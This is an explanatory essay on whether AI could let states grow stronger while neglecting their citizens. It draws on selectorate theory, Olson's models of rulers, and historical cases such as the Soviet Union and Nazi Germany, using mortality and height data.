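# Could AI let states build power while neglecting the welfare of their citizens?

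## Why states have needed their people, and what it would mean to stop needing them

States depend on their people to pay taxes, serve in armies and offices, and mostly obey the law without being forced. Historians and political scientists have long seen this dependence as one reason why rulers, even unelected ones, build clinics and schools, since a sick or hungry population pays little tax, makes poor soldiers and may revolt. The dependence has never guaranteed decent treatment, and some rulers have starved people whose labour they needed. But it has given even selfish rulers some reason to care how people live. The question is whether rulers could lose that reason and grow stronger for decades while their people do badly, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) would make that easier.

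This question is more pressing for autocracies, meaning regimes whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Citizens of a democracy who are doing badly can at least vote the government out, but citizens of an autocracy get most of their leverage from being needed by the state.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, extends the point to democracies. It argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them, and that this need may matter more than elections. Tax collection and public order, it argues, depend on people complying voluntarily most of the time. The paper draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced responsive institutions in Europe to rulers' need for money and recruits. This is a historical thesis, and evidence can count against it. If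 it is right, rulers who need their people less should treat them worse, other things being equal.

### Power, capacity and welfare

State power is a state's ability to get its way abroad and at home, by force, money or administration. Analysts can't observe that ability directly, so they usually count resources, but the count can mislead. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects to ranking countries by population and gross domestic product (GDP, the yearly output of an economy), and proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. China looks weaker on that measure than on the gross totals. A large population is both an asset, because people work, and a liability, because they must be fed. Which is larger depends a good deal on how healthy and skilled the people are.

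State capacity is narrower than power. It is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes collecting taxes, policing, counting its population, delivering services and enforcing laws. A small, well-run country may collect nearly all the tax it levies and still be unable to coerce a large neighbour. A poor country with a nuclear weapon can frighten its neighbours even if it can't keep a land register.

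In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, the political scientists Hanson and Sigman define state capacity as the ability to do the core jobs of a modern state, which they take to be protecting against outside threats, keeping internal order, providing basic infrastructure and raising revenue. They distinguish extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (using force) and administrative capacity (competent officials, records and reach across the territory), and they estimate a single score for each country and year from 1960 to 2015. They keep capacity separate from political priorities, because a researcher who judges capacity by its effects on society cannot tell a government that was unable to act from one that chose not to.

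That distinction matters because if high child mortality automatically counted as low capacity, a strong state that neglected its people would be impossible by definition. The separation is imperfect in practice, since Hanson and Sigman's administrative side includes the delivery of public services. They also find that the three sides are strongly interrelated, so a state that can tax and police its whole territory can probably run rural clinics too. If it has none, that is more likely because it chose not to run them than because it couldn't.

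Welfare means how well citizens live, measured by outcomes such as survival, nutrition, health, schooling and consumption. Welfare spending is only one means to those outcomes, and high spending can accompany poor results. The United States spends $14,885 per person a year on health, against an average of $5,967 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (OECD, 2025). Yet its life expectancy is 78.4 years, 2.7 below the average, and it has 217 preventable deaths per 100,000 people, against 145. The Commonwealth Fund (2026), a health-policy foundation, reports a newer American life expectancy of 79.0 years, for 2024, against an OECD average of 81.2. The spending total includes both private and public money, so it doesn't measure government spending alone. Some of the gap in outcomes also has little to do with medical care, since 35% of American adults report being obese, against 19%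 across the OECD.

The classic study, *The impact of public spending on health* (Filmer and Pritchett, 1999), compared child and infant mortality across countries, together with income, education and cultural factors. It found that independent variation in public health spending explained less than one-seventh of 1% of the differences in mortality. Economists still dispute this. Some later studies find that government health spending does save children's lives, especially in poorer countries, and others find that it does so only where governance is good. Either way, the amount a state spends on health is weak evidence of how its people are living, because the money may pay nurses who never turn up or build one expensive hospital in the capital.

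### The four dependencies

A ruler needs four things from citizens: their taxes, their military service, their work as officials and police, and their acquiescence.

The most visible way states depend on their people is through taxes. A baker pays sales tax on every loaf and income tax on the shop assistant's wages, and when the baker falls ill and shuts for a month, the treasury loses both. Rulers get most of the value of their people's work through taxes, although a state that owns the farms and factories can take the output directly. Some governments also have non-tax revenue, which is income that does not come from taxing citizens' work or spending, such as oil royalties. These governments have less reason to care whether the baker recovers.

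Rulers who need soldiers have a reason to keep their people healthy and educated, because an underweight recruit who cannot read a manual makes a worse soldier than one who grew up well fed and schooled. This reason is strongest when the army is large and drawn from the whole population, and weaker when a small professional force is enough.

States act through officials and police, who can quietly resist orders. A town clerk who dislikes a decree can leave the file at the bottom of the pile, and a constable can look the other way when the wanted man is a cousin. The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that no ruler had ever escaped this dependence and that only robot soldiers could end it. In a passage from *On Violence*, quoted at the start of the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture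 needs "the secret police and its net of informers". In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky writes that dictators also tend to promote loyal subordinates over able ones, because the able are best placed to mount a coup, and that the state governs worse as a result.

Rulers need acquiescence, which means that everyone else stays quiet. When the price of bread doubles, tram drivers can go to work, or they can leave the trams in the depot and protest in the main square. A ruler can keep people quiet by giving them benefits, from jobs for a few to public services for all, which political scientists call co-optation. A ruler can also frighten people, or arrest the few who might lead them, which is called targeted repression. Of these methods, only co-optation improves people's welfare.

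The four dependencies therefore do not give a ruler equal reason to care about the whole population. Officials and police are a small minority, so a ruler can pay them well while the countryside goes hungry. A few rich firms may supply most of the taxes. A ruler has reason to care about nearly everyone when the state relies on a broad tax base or a mass army, or when only general prosperity will keep people from protesting. So a regime can continue to need people while having little need for most of them.

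### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about guns and butter tend to slide between three statements, each of which calls for its own evidence.

One claim about budgets is that military spending crowds out social spending, meaning that money for arms reduces money for health, education or social protection. Suppose a government raises its defence budget by 2% of GDP. This crowds out health spending if the government pays for it by cutting hospital budgets, but may not if it borrows or raises taxes. A chart showing defence spending rising while health spending falls would not prove crowding out, because a recession or a new government might explain both trends.

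Another is that a regime neglects its people. This concerns priorities, and the evidence is what the regime did when it had a choice. A regime can neglect its people without building an army, since a ruler can spend the money on palaces or move it to foreign bank accounts. Cutting a school budget isn't always neglect. A government under invasion may cut school funding to buy shells and still be doing the best it can for students and teachers.

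The last claim is that power and welfare have decoupled: state power has risen over years while citizens' welfare has stagnated or fallen, without weakening the regime or leading to its overthrow. This claim is about outcomes over time, and neither of the others implies it. Health spending may fall without much effect on survival, as Filmer and Pritchett's result suggests, or families may pay the difference themselves. Conversely, the health budget can grow every year while officials steal the increase and people die younger, even if the regime sincerely lists health among its priorities.

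### A test for decoupling

Decoupling is the claim that matters most for the question about AI, and it is also the hardest to establish. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. State power rose over the period.
2. Citizens' welfare stagnated or fell, relative to what the country's resources allowed.
3. The regime did not pay for this in weakness or collapse.

A bigger army is not enough to meet the condition on power. Hanson and Sigman report earlier work by the political scientist Jessica Fortin-Rittenberger, who found large militaries equally common among states with weak and strong administrations. Revenue, control of territory and success in getting other governments to give way are better signs. The condition also requires change over time. A country whose state was always strong and whose people were always poor may be a grim place, but the state's power and the people's welfare have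 not diverged.

The phrase about resources matters a great deal for welfare, because a poor country with high child mortality may be doing all it can, while a rich one with middling figures may be doing very little. Susan Randolph, Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Terra Lawson-Remer built the Social and Economic Rights Fulfilment (SERF) Index to address this problem. The technical note to the SERF Index (2017) explains that figures such as school enrolment and infant mortality measure how far people enjoy a right, but not whether the state is meeting its obligations. For each level of GDP per head, the SERF Index (2025) takes the best result any country has achieved over the past several decades, and scores every other country at that income against this frontier. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative's *HRMI ESR 2025 Methodology Handbook* (2025) sets out income-adjusted scores adapted from the same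 method.

To illustrate the benchmark, suppose that among countries with an income of $5,000 per person, the best performers keep 98 of every 100 children alive to the age of five. Another country with that income keeps 94, four fewer than its income has made possible elsewhere. If its income doubles and it still keeps 94, the shortfall probably grows, even though the death rate has not risen. That would count as stagnation relative to resources. An outright fall in survival would be a stronger case, and the two should be labelled separately.

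The frontier takes income as given, so a ruler who wrecks the economy faces a lower standard the next year and may score respectably while people go hungry. GDP per head is also an average, and in an oil state much of it may never reach households. Raw trends in survival and nutrition therefore need to be reported alongside the adjusted scores.

The condition that the regime was not harmed by neglecting its people can only be judged over time. A government may build up its military for twenty years at its people's expense, look secure, and fall five years later, so a regime still in power can meet the condition only provisionally. Collapse doesn't prove that neglect harmed the regime, because regimes also lose wars or split over succession for reasons that have little to do with how their citizens lived. Evidence against decoupling would be harm that can be traced to the neglect, such as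 conscripts too unhealthy to serve, falling tax revenue, officials who stop obeying, or a revolt over food. Cases that fail this condition are still useful because they show which dependency held the ruler back.

### Where AI comes in

AI might make public services cheaper to provide, or enlarge the economy so that governments can pay for more of them without raising tax rates, the hopeful route in *AI and the Economy* (2026). It might also replace people in each of the four dependencies, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The two effects can occur together. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation erodes the tax base, and only a fall in public services' share of the economy makes up for the loss. The idea of a ruler who needs no human soldiers is much older than the technology. Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969) quoted a prediction that robots would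 make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years.

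## Formal models of when rulers provide for their people

Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of a ruler who wants only to stay in power and keep as much money as possible. Real rulers are seldom so single-minded, but if even this ruler would pay for schools in some circumstances, people in those circumstances don't have to rely on goodwill. The models also help to identify what would have to change before the ruler stopped paying.

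The best-known formal model is selectorate theory. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow published its core in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

### Keeping supporters loyal

The theory starts from the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. The ruler picks this coalition, of size W, from the selectorate, a larger group of size S that includes everyone with some say in who rules. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition is however many voters it takes to win. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the coalition its central committee.

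The ruler has a fixed budget, R, to spend on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, such as state-granted monopolies, which go only to coalition members. The ruler keeps whatever is left. A challenger then offers a rival package, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two. The ruler loses power if the challenger can win over enough of the coalition and form a new one, so the ruler looks for the cheapest package that will beat the challenger's best offer.

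The cheapest way for a leader to keep supporters loyal depends on W, the number of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. Private rewards cost more as more people must receive them, while a public good costs the same however many people enjoy it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, who could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person. With 10 supporters, the leader could instead give each of them $100 in private rewards, which they would prefer. With 100 supporters, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good.

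An illustration with invented numbers shows how the mix changes between these extremes. Suppose each supporter's satisfaction is √x + √g, where x is the amount of public goods and g the private reward. A unit of public goods costs p, so the budget is p·x + W·g = R. The ruler gets the most loyalty for the money when the last coin spent on public goods adds as much satisfaction as the last coin spent on private rewards, which happens when p√x = W√g. Solving for x and g puts the share of spending that goes to public goods at W/(W+p). With p at 1,000 and a budget of one million, the results are:

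| Coalition size, W | Share spent on public goods | Public goods, x | Private reward per supporter, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 91 | 9,091 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 9,000 | 90% | 900 | 11 |

People outside the coalition get only the public goods, so they receive nearly ten times as much in the bottom row as in the top row, even though the ruler is equally selfish in both.

However, the result depends on the square roots. If satisfaction is ln x + ln g instead, the ruler always spends half the budget on public goods, whether the coalition has 100 members or 9,000, and outsiders gain nothing from a larger coalition. If supporters find cash an even poorer substitute for clean water, the share spent on public goods falls as the coalition grows. The theory therefore needs assumptions about tastes as well as institutions. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic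 peace, and public goods provision*, object more broadly that the link between inclusive regimes and public goods rests on modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions don't justify. In their simpler models, leaders of inclusive regimes do not clearly rely on public goods, though they may be more likely to provide "club goods", which benefit a group and exclude everyone else.

The size of the selectorate affects how much a ruler must give coalition members to keep them loyal. A challenger can promise them rewards today but can't credibly promise them a place in the coalition after taking power, because a new ruler may prefer other people. A defector's chance of getting a place is about W/S. If 100 people from a selectorate of 10,000 will be in the next coalition, a current member who defects has a 1% chance of joining it, so modest rewards are enough to keep that member loyal.

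In a classroom version of the model, from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), the ruler provides a public good worth 1 to every citizen only if its price is below W, the size of the coalition. Suppose the good costs 1,000, the budget is 50,000, and the country has a million citizens, a selectorate of 10,000 and a coalition of 100. The challenger's best offer is worth 5.9 to each member of the selectorate, counting the small chance of a place in the new coalition. The ruler can match it by giving each of the 100 supporters 5.9, or 590 in all, and keep the other 49,410. The ruler therefore doesn't provide a good worth a million in total to citizens, although the budget could pay for it many times over. With a coalition of 2,000, the ruler would provide the good and have to spend 10,800 in all to stay in power.

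### When welfare pays for itself

The budget in that model is fixed, but a real ruler's budget depends partly on how productive people are. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A bandit who settles down and steals from the same people every year does better by taking only part of what they produce and protecting them from other thieves. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects apparently much preferred his heavy taxes to the raids of roving bandits.

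A ruler of this kind funds schools only if the treasury gets back more than it spends. Suppose the state spends 10 million on schools, and the better-educated workforce then produces 40 million more in taxable output. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back 12 million, so even a selfish ruler comes out 2 million ahead. If the extra output is only 20 million, the treasury gets back 6 million and the selfish ruler doesn't build the schools, though the country would have gained 10 million from them. Olson's general rule is that a ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will spend on public goods until the last unit of money spent raises that income by three units. At a tax rate of 30%, the last unit must raise income by 3.3 units, and at 10% it must raise income by 10. A state too weak to collect much tax therefore has less reason to invest in its people, even when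 its ruler is secure.

How long a ruler expects to stay in power also matters, because schooling pays off slowly. If the 40 million arrives evenly over twenty years, a ruler who expects to last ten expects to collect only 6 million in taxes, so will not spend the 10 million. Olson argued that a ruler who expects a short tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that time, and that uncertainty over succession is one reason autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation.

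In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a ruling majority takes less from the rest of society than an autocrat would, because its members also earn their living in the market. When the economy shrinks, they lose wages as well as tax revenue, whereas the autocrat loses only tax revenue.

This reasoning has two limits that matter for decoupling. It gives rulers a reason to pay for welfare that makes people more productive, but not to care for a retired miner who will never pay income tax again. It also doesn't stop them from spending the proceeds on weapons. Olson thought that the main social cost of autocrats came from their appetite for "military power, international prestige, and larger domains", citing the Soviet Union as an example. Such a ruler may educate engineers well because the army needs what they build, while leaving the engineers'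 parents short of food.

AI could lower or raise the return on schooling. If machines did most of the work, another year of schooling might add less to output, and the 40 million in the example could fall to 20 million. If AI made teaching much cheaper, the same schools might cost 5 million, and they would pay for themselves even if the gain were only 20 million.

### Revolts, and money that does not come from taxpayers

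In the original selectorate model, nobody outside the coalition can threaten the ruler. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that outsiders can only work less when taxes rise too high. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) added the possibility of revolution in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*.

In this version, the state's revenue is F + t·N·f(x), where F is non-tax revenue, including foreign aid, t is the tax rate, N is the number of taxpayers, and f(x) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with public goods. Some public goods, including a free press, freedom of assembly and transparent government, also help people organise against the ruler. People revolt when ρ·G is greater than k, where ρ is the chance that a revolt succeeds, G is what they would gain if it did, and k is what they would lose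 by taking part.

The ruler can prevent a revolt by making people more content or by making it harder for them to organise. Suppose that G is 50, ρ is 0.3 and k is 10. Then ρ·G is 15, which exceeds k, so people revolt. More public services might reduce G, the gain from overthrowing the government, to 30. Even if people could then organise slightly better, raising ρ to 0.32, ρ·G would be 9.6 and they would not revolt. The ruler could instead close newspapers and ban meetings. People would be angrier, and G might rise to 60, but if ρ, the chance of success, dropped to 0.15, ρ·G would be 9 and they would not revolt either.

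In a numerical example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, a ruler with a coalition of fewer than 39 provides so few public goods that opponents can't organise, and one with a coalition of more than 662 provides so many that people don't want to revolt. Between those sizes, a ruler who does nothing faces a revolution. The better response is to cut public goods if the coalition is no larger than 494 and to expand them if it is larger, because compensating supporters with private rewards becomes expensive as the coalition grows.

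A ruler's source of revenue changes this choice. Closing newspapers and restricting travel also damages the economy, since traders need news and workers need to travel. Suppose one ruler collects 90 from taxes and 10 from oil, while another collects 20 from taxes and 80 from oil. A crackdown that shrinks taxable output by a fifth costs the first ruler 18 and the second only 4. The second can therefore afford repression that would leave the first unable to pay supporters.

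Non-tax revenue such as oil income helps a ruler pay for repression, but it also makes revolution more attractive, because ordinary people see little of the money under a small coalition and could expect more under a larger one. In the model, a ruler with a small coalition has to cut public goods further as oil income grows.

The ruler's response also affects who holds power later. Expanding public goods makes supporters less loyal, because they would enjoy those goods under a new ruler too. Enlarging the coalition, which means democratising, can also become worthwhile. Cutting public goods and paying supporters more privately makes a place in the coalition more valuable, and those who expect to keep their places become more willing to accept a purge. Supporters usually resist purges because each might be a victim, so a ruler has to act by surprise. Saddam Hussein did so in July 1979, six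 days after becoming president of Iraq. He read out the names of 68 alleged plotters at a meeting of leading officials, and those he had not named cheered. The state later executed 22 of the 68.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, tested these ideas using records of when leaders around the world took and lost office. For leaders with small coalitions, a marked rise in protests, riots and strikes over three years raised the risk of losing office by about 20–30%, though the effect was not statistically significant after controlling for repression. Such unrest made no difference to the risk for leaders with large coalitions. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP roughly halved the risk for a small-coalition leader. Oil income of that size cut it by about 20%, but neither oil nor foreign aid had a statistically significant effect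 when the analysis included both. Oil income worth 10% of GDP was also associated with a decline in coalition size over three years, but of only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are correlations, and oil states differ from other states in many ways besides revenue. Natural experiments, in which some governments receive money almost by chance, give better evidence of what oil money does. The findings on leaders' survival in office and on coalition size also don't measure how citizens live.

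Smith (2023) tested a later version of the theory and found that whether institutions become more or less accountable depends on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater threat. When both threats are high, leaders must guess which is worse, and institutions become volatile.

### Does coalition size explain welfare?

*The Logic of Political Survival* supported the original theory with many statistical tests. It measured the size of each country's coalition as the share of four features present: a non-military regime, a chief executive chosen by means other than inheritance or an unopposed election, open recruitment to that office, and competitive parties. Larger coalitions were associated with more education spending, lower illiteracy, more immunisation and longer lives.

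However, this score closely tracks democracy, with a correlation of about 0.8, so effects attributed to broad coalitions might come from something else about democracies. The book's regressions were meant to control for this, but they included only the part of democracy that coalition size did not predict. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) proved that this method attributes everything coalition size shares with democracy to coalition size, and produces the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out altogether.

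When Clarke and Stone put democracy back into the analysis, 33 of the book's 70 estimates either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book had estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, but Clarke and Stone found this to be more than four times too high, leaving a gap of about three years. The estimated effect on illiteracy was about three times too high. A few results became stronger, including those for numbers of doctors and immunity to measles.

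Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting that the method was wrong but not that the theory had failed. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted and statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

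The reply recovers much of the evidence for the theory, but it depends on separating coalition size from other features of democracy, which is hard to do with a score that can take only five values. When Clarke and Stone tried another measure of coalition size relative to the selectorate, only 2 results supported the theory, 17 were insignificant and 10 contradicted it. The statistics make it reasonable to expect that people do better, on average, where rulers answer to more of them. They are much weaker evidence that coalition size explains why some autocracies treat people better than others, which is what matters most for decoupling. China, Vietnam and North Korea all had the same unchanged score for nearly the whole period the data cover.

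### Narrow coalitions that provided

Those three countries plainly differed in how they treated their people. Under one ruling party, China had both the famine of the Great Leap Forward and, after 1978, rapid growth with large reductions in poverty. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) also compares Taiwan and South Korea, where small elites excluded most people from power and repressed organised labour, but invested in education and infrastructure. North Korea, by contrast, fits the theory well, because a small circle of family members, party officials and officers lived comfortably while the country went hungry.

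Hanson and Gallagher conclude that the coalition's membership matters at least as much as its size. Selectorate theory assumes that all coalition members have the same tastes, so replacing a general with a factory owner changes nothing. But membership mattered a great deal in China, where the coalition stayed about the same size while its members acquired an interest in growth. Deng Xiaoping gave provincial officials more control over money and a stake in economic reform, and the party promoted local officials partly on their areas' growth and foreign investment.

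They also object that the revolution model combines all public goods into a single quantity, x, which covers clinics, roads, a free press and the right to assemble, so a ruler who wants more clinics must also accept a freer press. Actual governments choose these goods separately. Chinese state firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, and many observers expected widespread unrest. Gallagher and Hanson describe how the authorities often paid protesting workers the wages and pensions they were owed and imprisoned the organisers. The state also expanded unemployment insurance and income support for poor city-dwellers. The model rules out this combination of co-optation and targeted repression.

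If, as this objection holds, a government can provide clinics without allowing a free press, then a narrow coalition need not mean poor health. But a government can also neglect people's health while keeping them from organising, and the size of its coalition need not determine which it does. The political scientist Xu Xu has modelled how digital surveillance affects this choice by making it cheaper to find and arrest opponents than to buy people off.

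Bueno de Mesquita himself moved somewhat closer to the critics' position in an article on China with George Downs, which Gallagher and Hanson discuss. The article distinguishes public goods that help an economy grow from those that help opponents organise, and argues that lasting autocracies provide the first kind and withhold the second. This argument can account for the Chinese government's record, but it no longer relies on coalition size.

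Olson's calculation accounts for the East Asian cases more easily. Taiwan and South Korea had few natural resources, so their rulers could become rich and buy arms only by making their people more productive. Both also faced a Communist rival that claimed their territory, which made discontent at home more dangerous. The political scientists Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater call this combination of danger and scarcity "systemic vulnerability". Systemic vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, because China under Mao and North Korea were also poor, had been through civil war and faced hostile neighbours. Their rulers also wanted industrial strength, but they pursued it through a planned economy and collective farms.

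## Historical cases in which states armed while their people went short

Mao's government tested its first atomic bomb three years after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Hundreds of thousands of North Koreans died of hunger in the 1990s, and the country now has missiles that can probably reach the United States. The Soviet Union under Stalin and Germany under Hitler also built up their strength while many of their people ate badly. All four may be cases of states building power while neglecting their citizens' welfare.

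The four cases can show whether a state can build power while neglecting its citizens' welfare, how long this has lasted and how it came about. They can't show how often arming hurts people, because they were chosen for their extremely bad outcomes. That choice leaves out states such as Taiwan and South Korea, which armed and provided well for their citizens. The four states studied here were all dictatorships that controlled the supply or price of food, so comparing them can't separate the effects of arming from those of dictatorship or food controls.

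### The Soviet Union

From the late 1920s Stalin's government forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain to feed factory towns and pay for imported machinery. Industry grew very fast. According to economic historians, military spending rose from a few percent of national output when this drive began to about a sixth by 1940. The government hid part of this spending by falsifying its published military budgets from 1931 to 1933 to influence the disarmament talks in Geneva (Harrison 2003, *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*).

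Famine struck the Soviet Union in 1932–33. Demographers using archival records put the population loss in Ukraine at 2.6 million, out of about 34 million people, and the historians Davies and Wheatcroft estimate up to 6.5 million deaths across the whole country. Scholars still dispute whether Stalin intended the famine or whether it resulted from forced collectivisation and bad harvests. Cities suffered less because the government had rationed food there since 1928–29.

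In *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union*, Brainerd (2008) used body height to assess living standards because Soviet economic statistics were unreliable. Children who eat too little or are often ill grow less, and early childhood largely determines adult height. Although genes explain much of the difference in height between individuals, they explain very little of the difference between the averages of large populations. Ten-year-old boys in Moscow averaged 128 cm if born in 1915 and 132 cm if born in 1929, but boys born in Moscow and Kharkov in the late 1930s were almost exactly as tall as those born ten to twenty years earlier. Surveys from most of the eight regions with suitable data also show a drop in height among children who were born during the famine or were in the womb at the time.

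These surveys covered schoolchildren, and some left out the sickly, so the true averages were probably lower. Heights also stalled during early industrialisation in Britain and the United States, so crowding and pollution may account for part of the Soviet stagnation. Still, the years from 1929 to 1940 meet the three conditions fairly well. Soviet industry and the army grew greatly, people's bodies showed no benefit from rapid economic growth, and the regime survived to win a war that killed 26 to 27 million of its people.

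After the Second World War the Soviet Union became a nuclear superpower while its people's health improved, so heavy arming did not rule out better lives in this period. Between 1945 and 1969 the height of the average Soviet child rose from about the 10th to about the 40th percentile of American growth charts, and Russian men born in 1970 were about as tall as American men. In Russia, deaths in the first year of life fell from over 200 per 1,000 births in 1940 to 26.6 in 1965, although the Soviet definition left out some very premature babies and so understated the rate by about a fifth. Brainerd credits free health care, more schooling for women and better food, though her regressions can't show how much each contributed. The supply of calories from animal products nearly doubled between 1940 and 1965.

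The improvement ended in the mid-1960s. Soviet men lived 2.5 years less than American men in 1965 and nearly 8.5 years less in 1980. Children's heights stagnated or fell in several cities, and infant mortality rose in the early 1970s, after which the government stopped publishing the figures. Yet while men were dying younger, household consumption per person kept growing at least as fast as in the rich Western countries until 1980, though from a much lower base. Alcohol probably contributed to the men's earlier deaths. State sales rose from 4.6 litres of pure alcohol per person in 1960 to 10.6 in 1979, not counting home-distilled vodka.

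#### How heavy was the defence burden?

Nobody knows how much the Soviet Union spent on arms, so it is hard to show that this spending caused the decline. In the 1970s the government reported spending 17 or 18 billion roubles a year, but it hid weapons purchases and military research under other budget headings. Analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated the number of tanks, missiles and soldiers, priced each item, and added them up. William Lee, who had left the agency and become a critic, subtracted civilian purchases from the output of Soviet engineering factories and counted the rest as weapons. The economist Dmitri Steinberg tried to reconstruct hidden flows in the national accounts. Harrison compared the resulting estimates for 1980.

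| Estimate for 1980 | Defence as a share of Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 2.8% |
| Soviet budget as revised in 1989 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg | 13.1% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| William Lee | 15.0–17.1% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 15.5–17.3% |

Harrison also examined a photocopied report, signed by a party official named Konoplev, that a colleague of his had received anonymously. It puts military spending in 1980 at 165.56 billion roubles, which would be about 27% of output. But its figures are suspiciously neat, with upkeep of the armed forces at exactly 40% of the five-year total and weapons purchases at exactly 25%. Harrison scored the document 21 out of 40 for authenticity, about what chance would give.

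American estimates of the share of Soviet output spent on defence also changed. A Department of Defense (1975) paper argued that 10 to 20% was much more likely than the 6 to 8% in earlier CIA studies. A later CIA assessment estimated that the share was about 14%, twice the US share, and had been roughly constant since 1965. If that is right, a growing defence share can't explain why health got worse from the mid-1960s. But a constant share of a slowing economy could still have left less and less for hospitals and clean water.

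#### Did defence cause the slowdown?

Harrison explains why a heavy defence burden need not slow an economy for long. If the government takes the money from household consumption, people are poorer from then on, but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it takes the money from investment, growth slows until the stock of machinery settles at a smaller size, and then recovers. A decades-long slowdown requires another cause, such as factories that can't easily replace workers with machines. These factories need ever more investment to keep output growing, so a fixed defence share restricts growth more each year.

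Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, concluded that defence spending had contributed only modestly to the decline. They mainly blamed the difficulty of replacing workers with machines, which made each new machine add less to output than the last. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their statistical work and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, summarises the criticism: the Soviet data are too poor to show how easily machines could replace workers. This weakens Easterly and Fischer's main explanation but does not strengthen the case that defence spending was to blame.

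The timing of the Soviet economy's collapse doesn't fit the idea that the arms race caused it. Gorbachev cut military ambitions in the late 1980s to make room for investment and consumption, but the economy began to collapse in 1990 anyway. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* observed that earlier leaders had not treated cost as a major factor in military decisions. They may not have known the cost, since one military source that Harrison cites said only four men knew the true total.

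The Soviet Union from 1965 to 1991 is an uncertain case. The state caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons while men's life expectancy fell, and it kept this up for about twenty years. It then collapsed, but there is little evidence either way on whether poor health or the neglect of consumers was the cause.

### Nazi Germany, 1933–37

Hitler's government increased its spending on arms fifteenfold between 1932 and 1937, from 0.9 billion to 13.7 billion Reichsmarks in constant prices, or from about 1% of national output to more than a tenth. The figures come from *Autarchy, Market Disintegration, and Health* (Baten and Wagner 2002), which stops in 1937 to exclude the effects of the war and the worst persecution. Output grew by about 55% between 1933 and 1937, but private consumption grew by only 19%. Public health spending also rose, but in 1937 it was 0.4% of what the government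 spent on arms.

Germany's death rate, which had been falling for years, rose from 108 per 10,000 people in 1932, the worst year of the Depression, to 117 in 1937, while the European average kept falling. Life expectancy at age one fell by 0.4 years in Germany while it rose by 1.3 years in France. The death rate rose most among children aged five to fifteen, by 13.6%. In Stuttgart and Leipzig, the only two cities whose records for these years survive, schoolchildren's heights rose quickly in the 1920s and then stalled or fell.

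Baten and Wagner's term "crisis" may be too strong. The death rate in 1937 was almost the same as in 1928, and the year they compare 1937 with was unusually good. Death rates rose by 1 to 3% in most age groups, and infant mortality fell by nearly a fifth, though it also fell in most of Europe. Still, output was booming, so Germans should have been getting healthier. By the test's standard of what resources allowed, their welfare was falling behind.

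Baten and Wagner trace much of the damage to food policy. Germany was short of foreign currency and spent what it had on raw materials for weapons, such as Swedish iron, when it could have bought Danish cattle. Cattle slaughter fell on the northern coast, which had relied on imported livestock. In 1936 it was 37% lower than in 1929 in Schleswig-Holstein and 65% lower in Mecklenburg. The government also held down the price of milk and bread to please city workers, so farmers ate their produce or sold it illegally. Police at one Bavarian village station confiscated 193 pounds of butter from four women traders.

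Deaths rose most where food imports had mattered most, as we would expect if protein shortages were killing people. Across 184 Prussian cities, the death rate rose almost 6 percentage points more in regions that had depended on imported food, after allowing for city size, industry and the number of old people. It rose about 18 points more in the biggest cities than in small towns, which could get food from nearby farms. The rise was no bigger in cities with a larger Jewish population, so persecution doesn't explain the general pattern.

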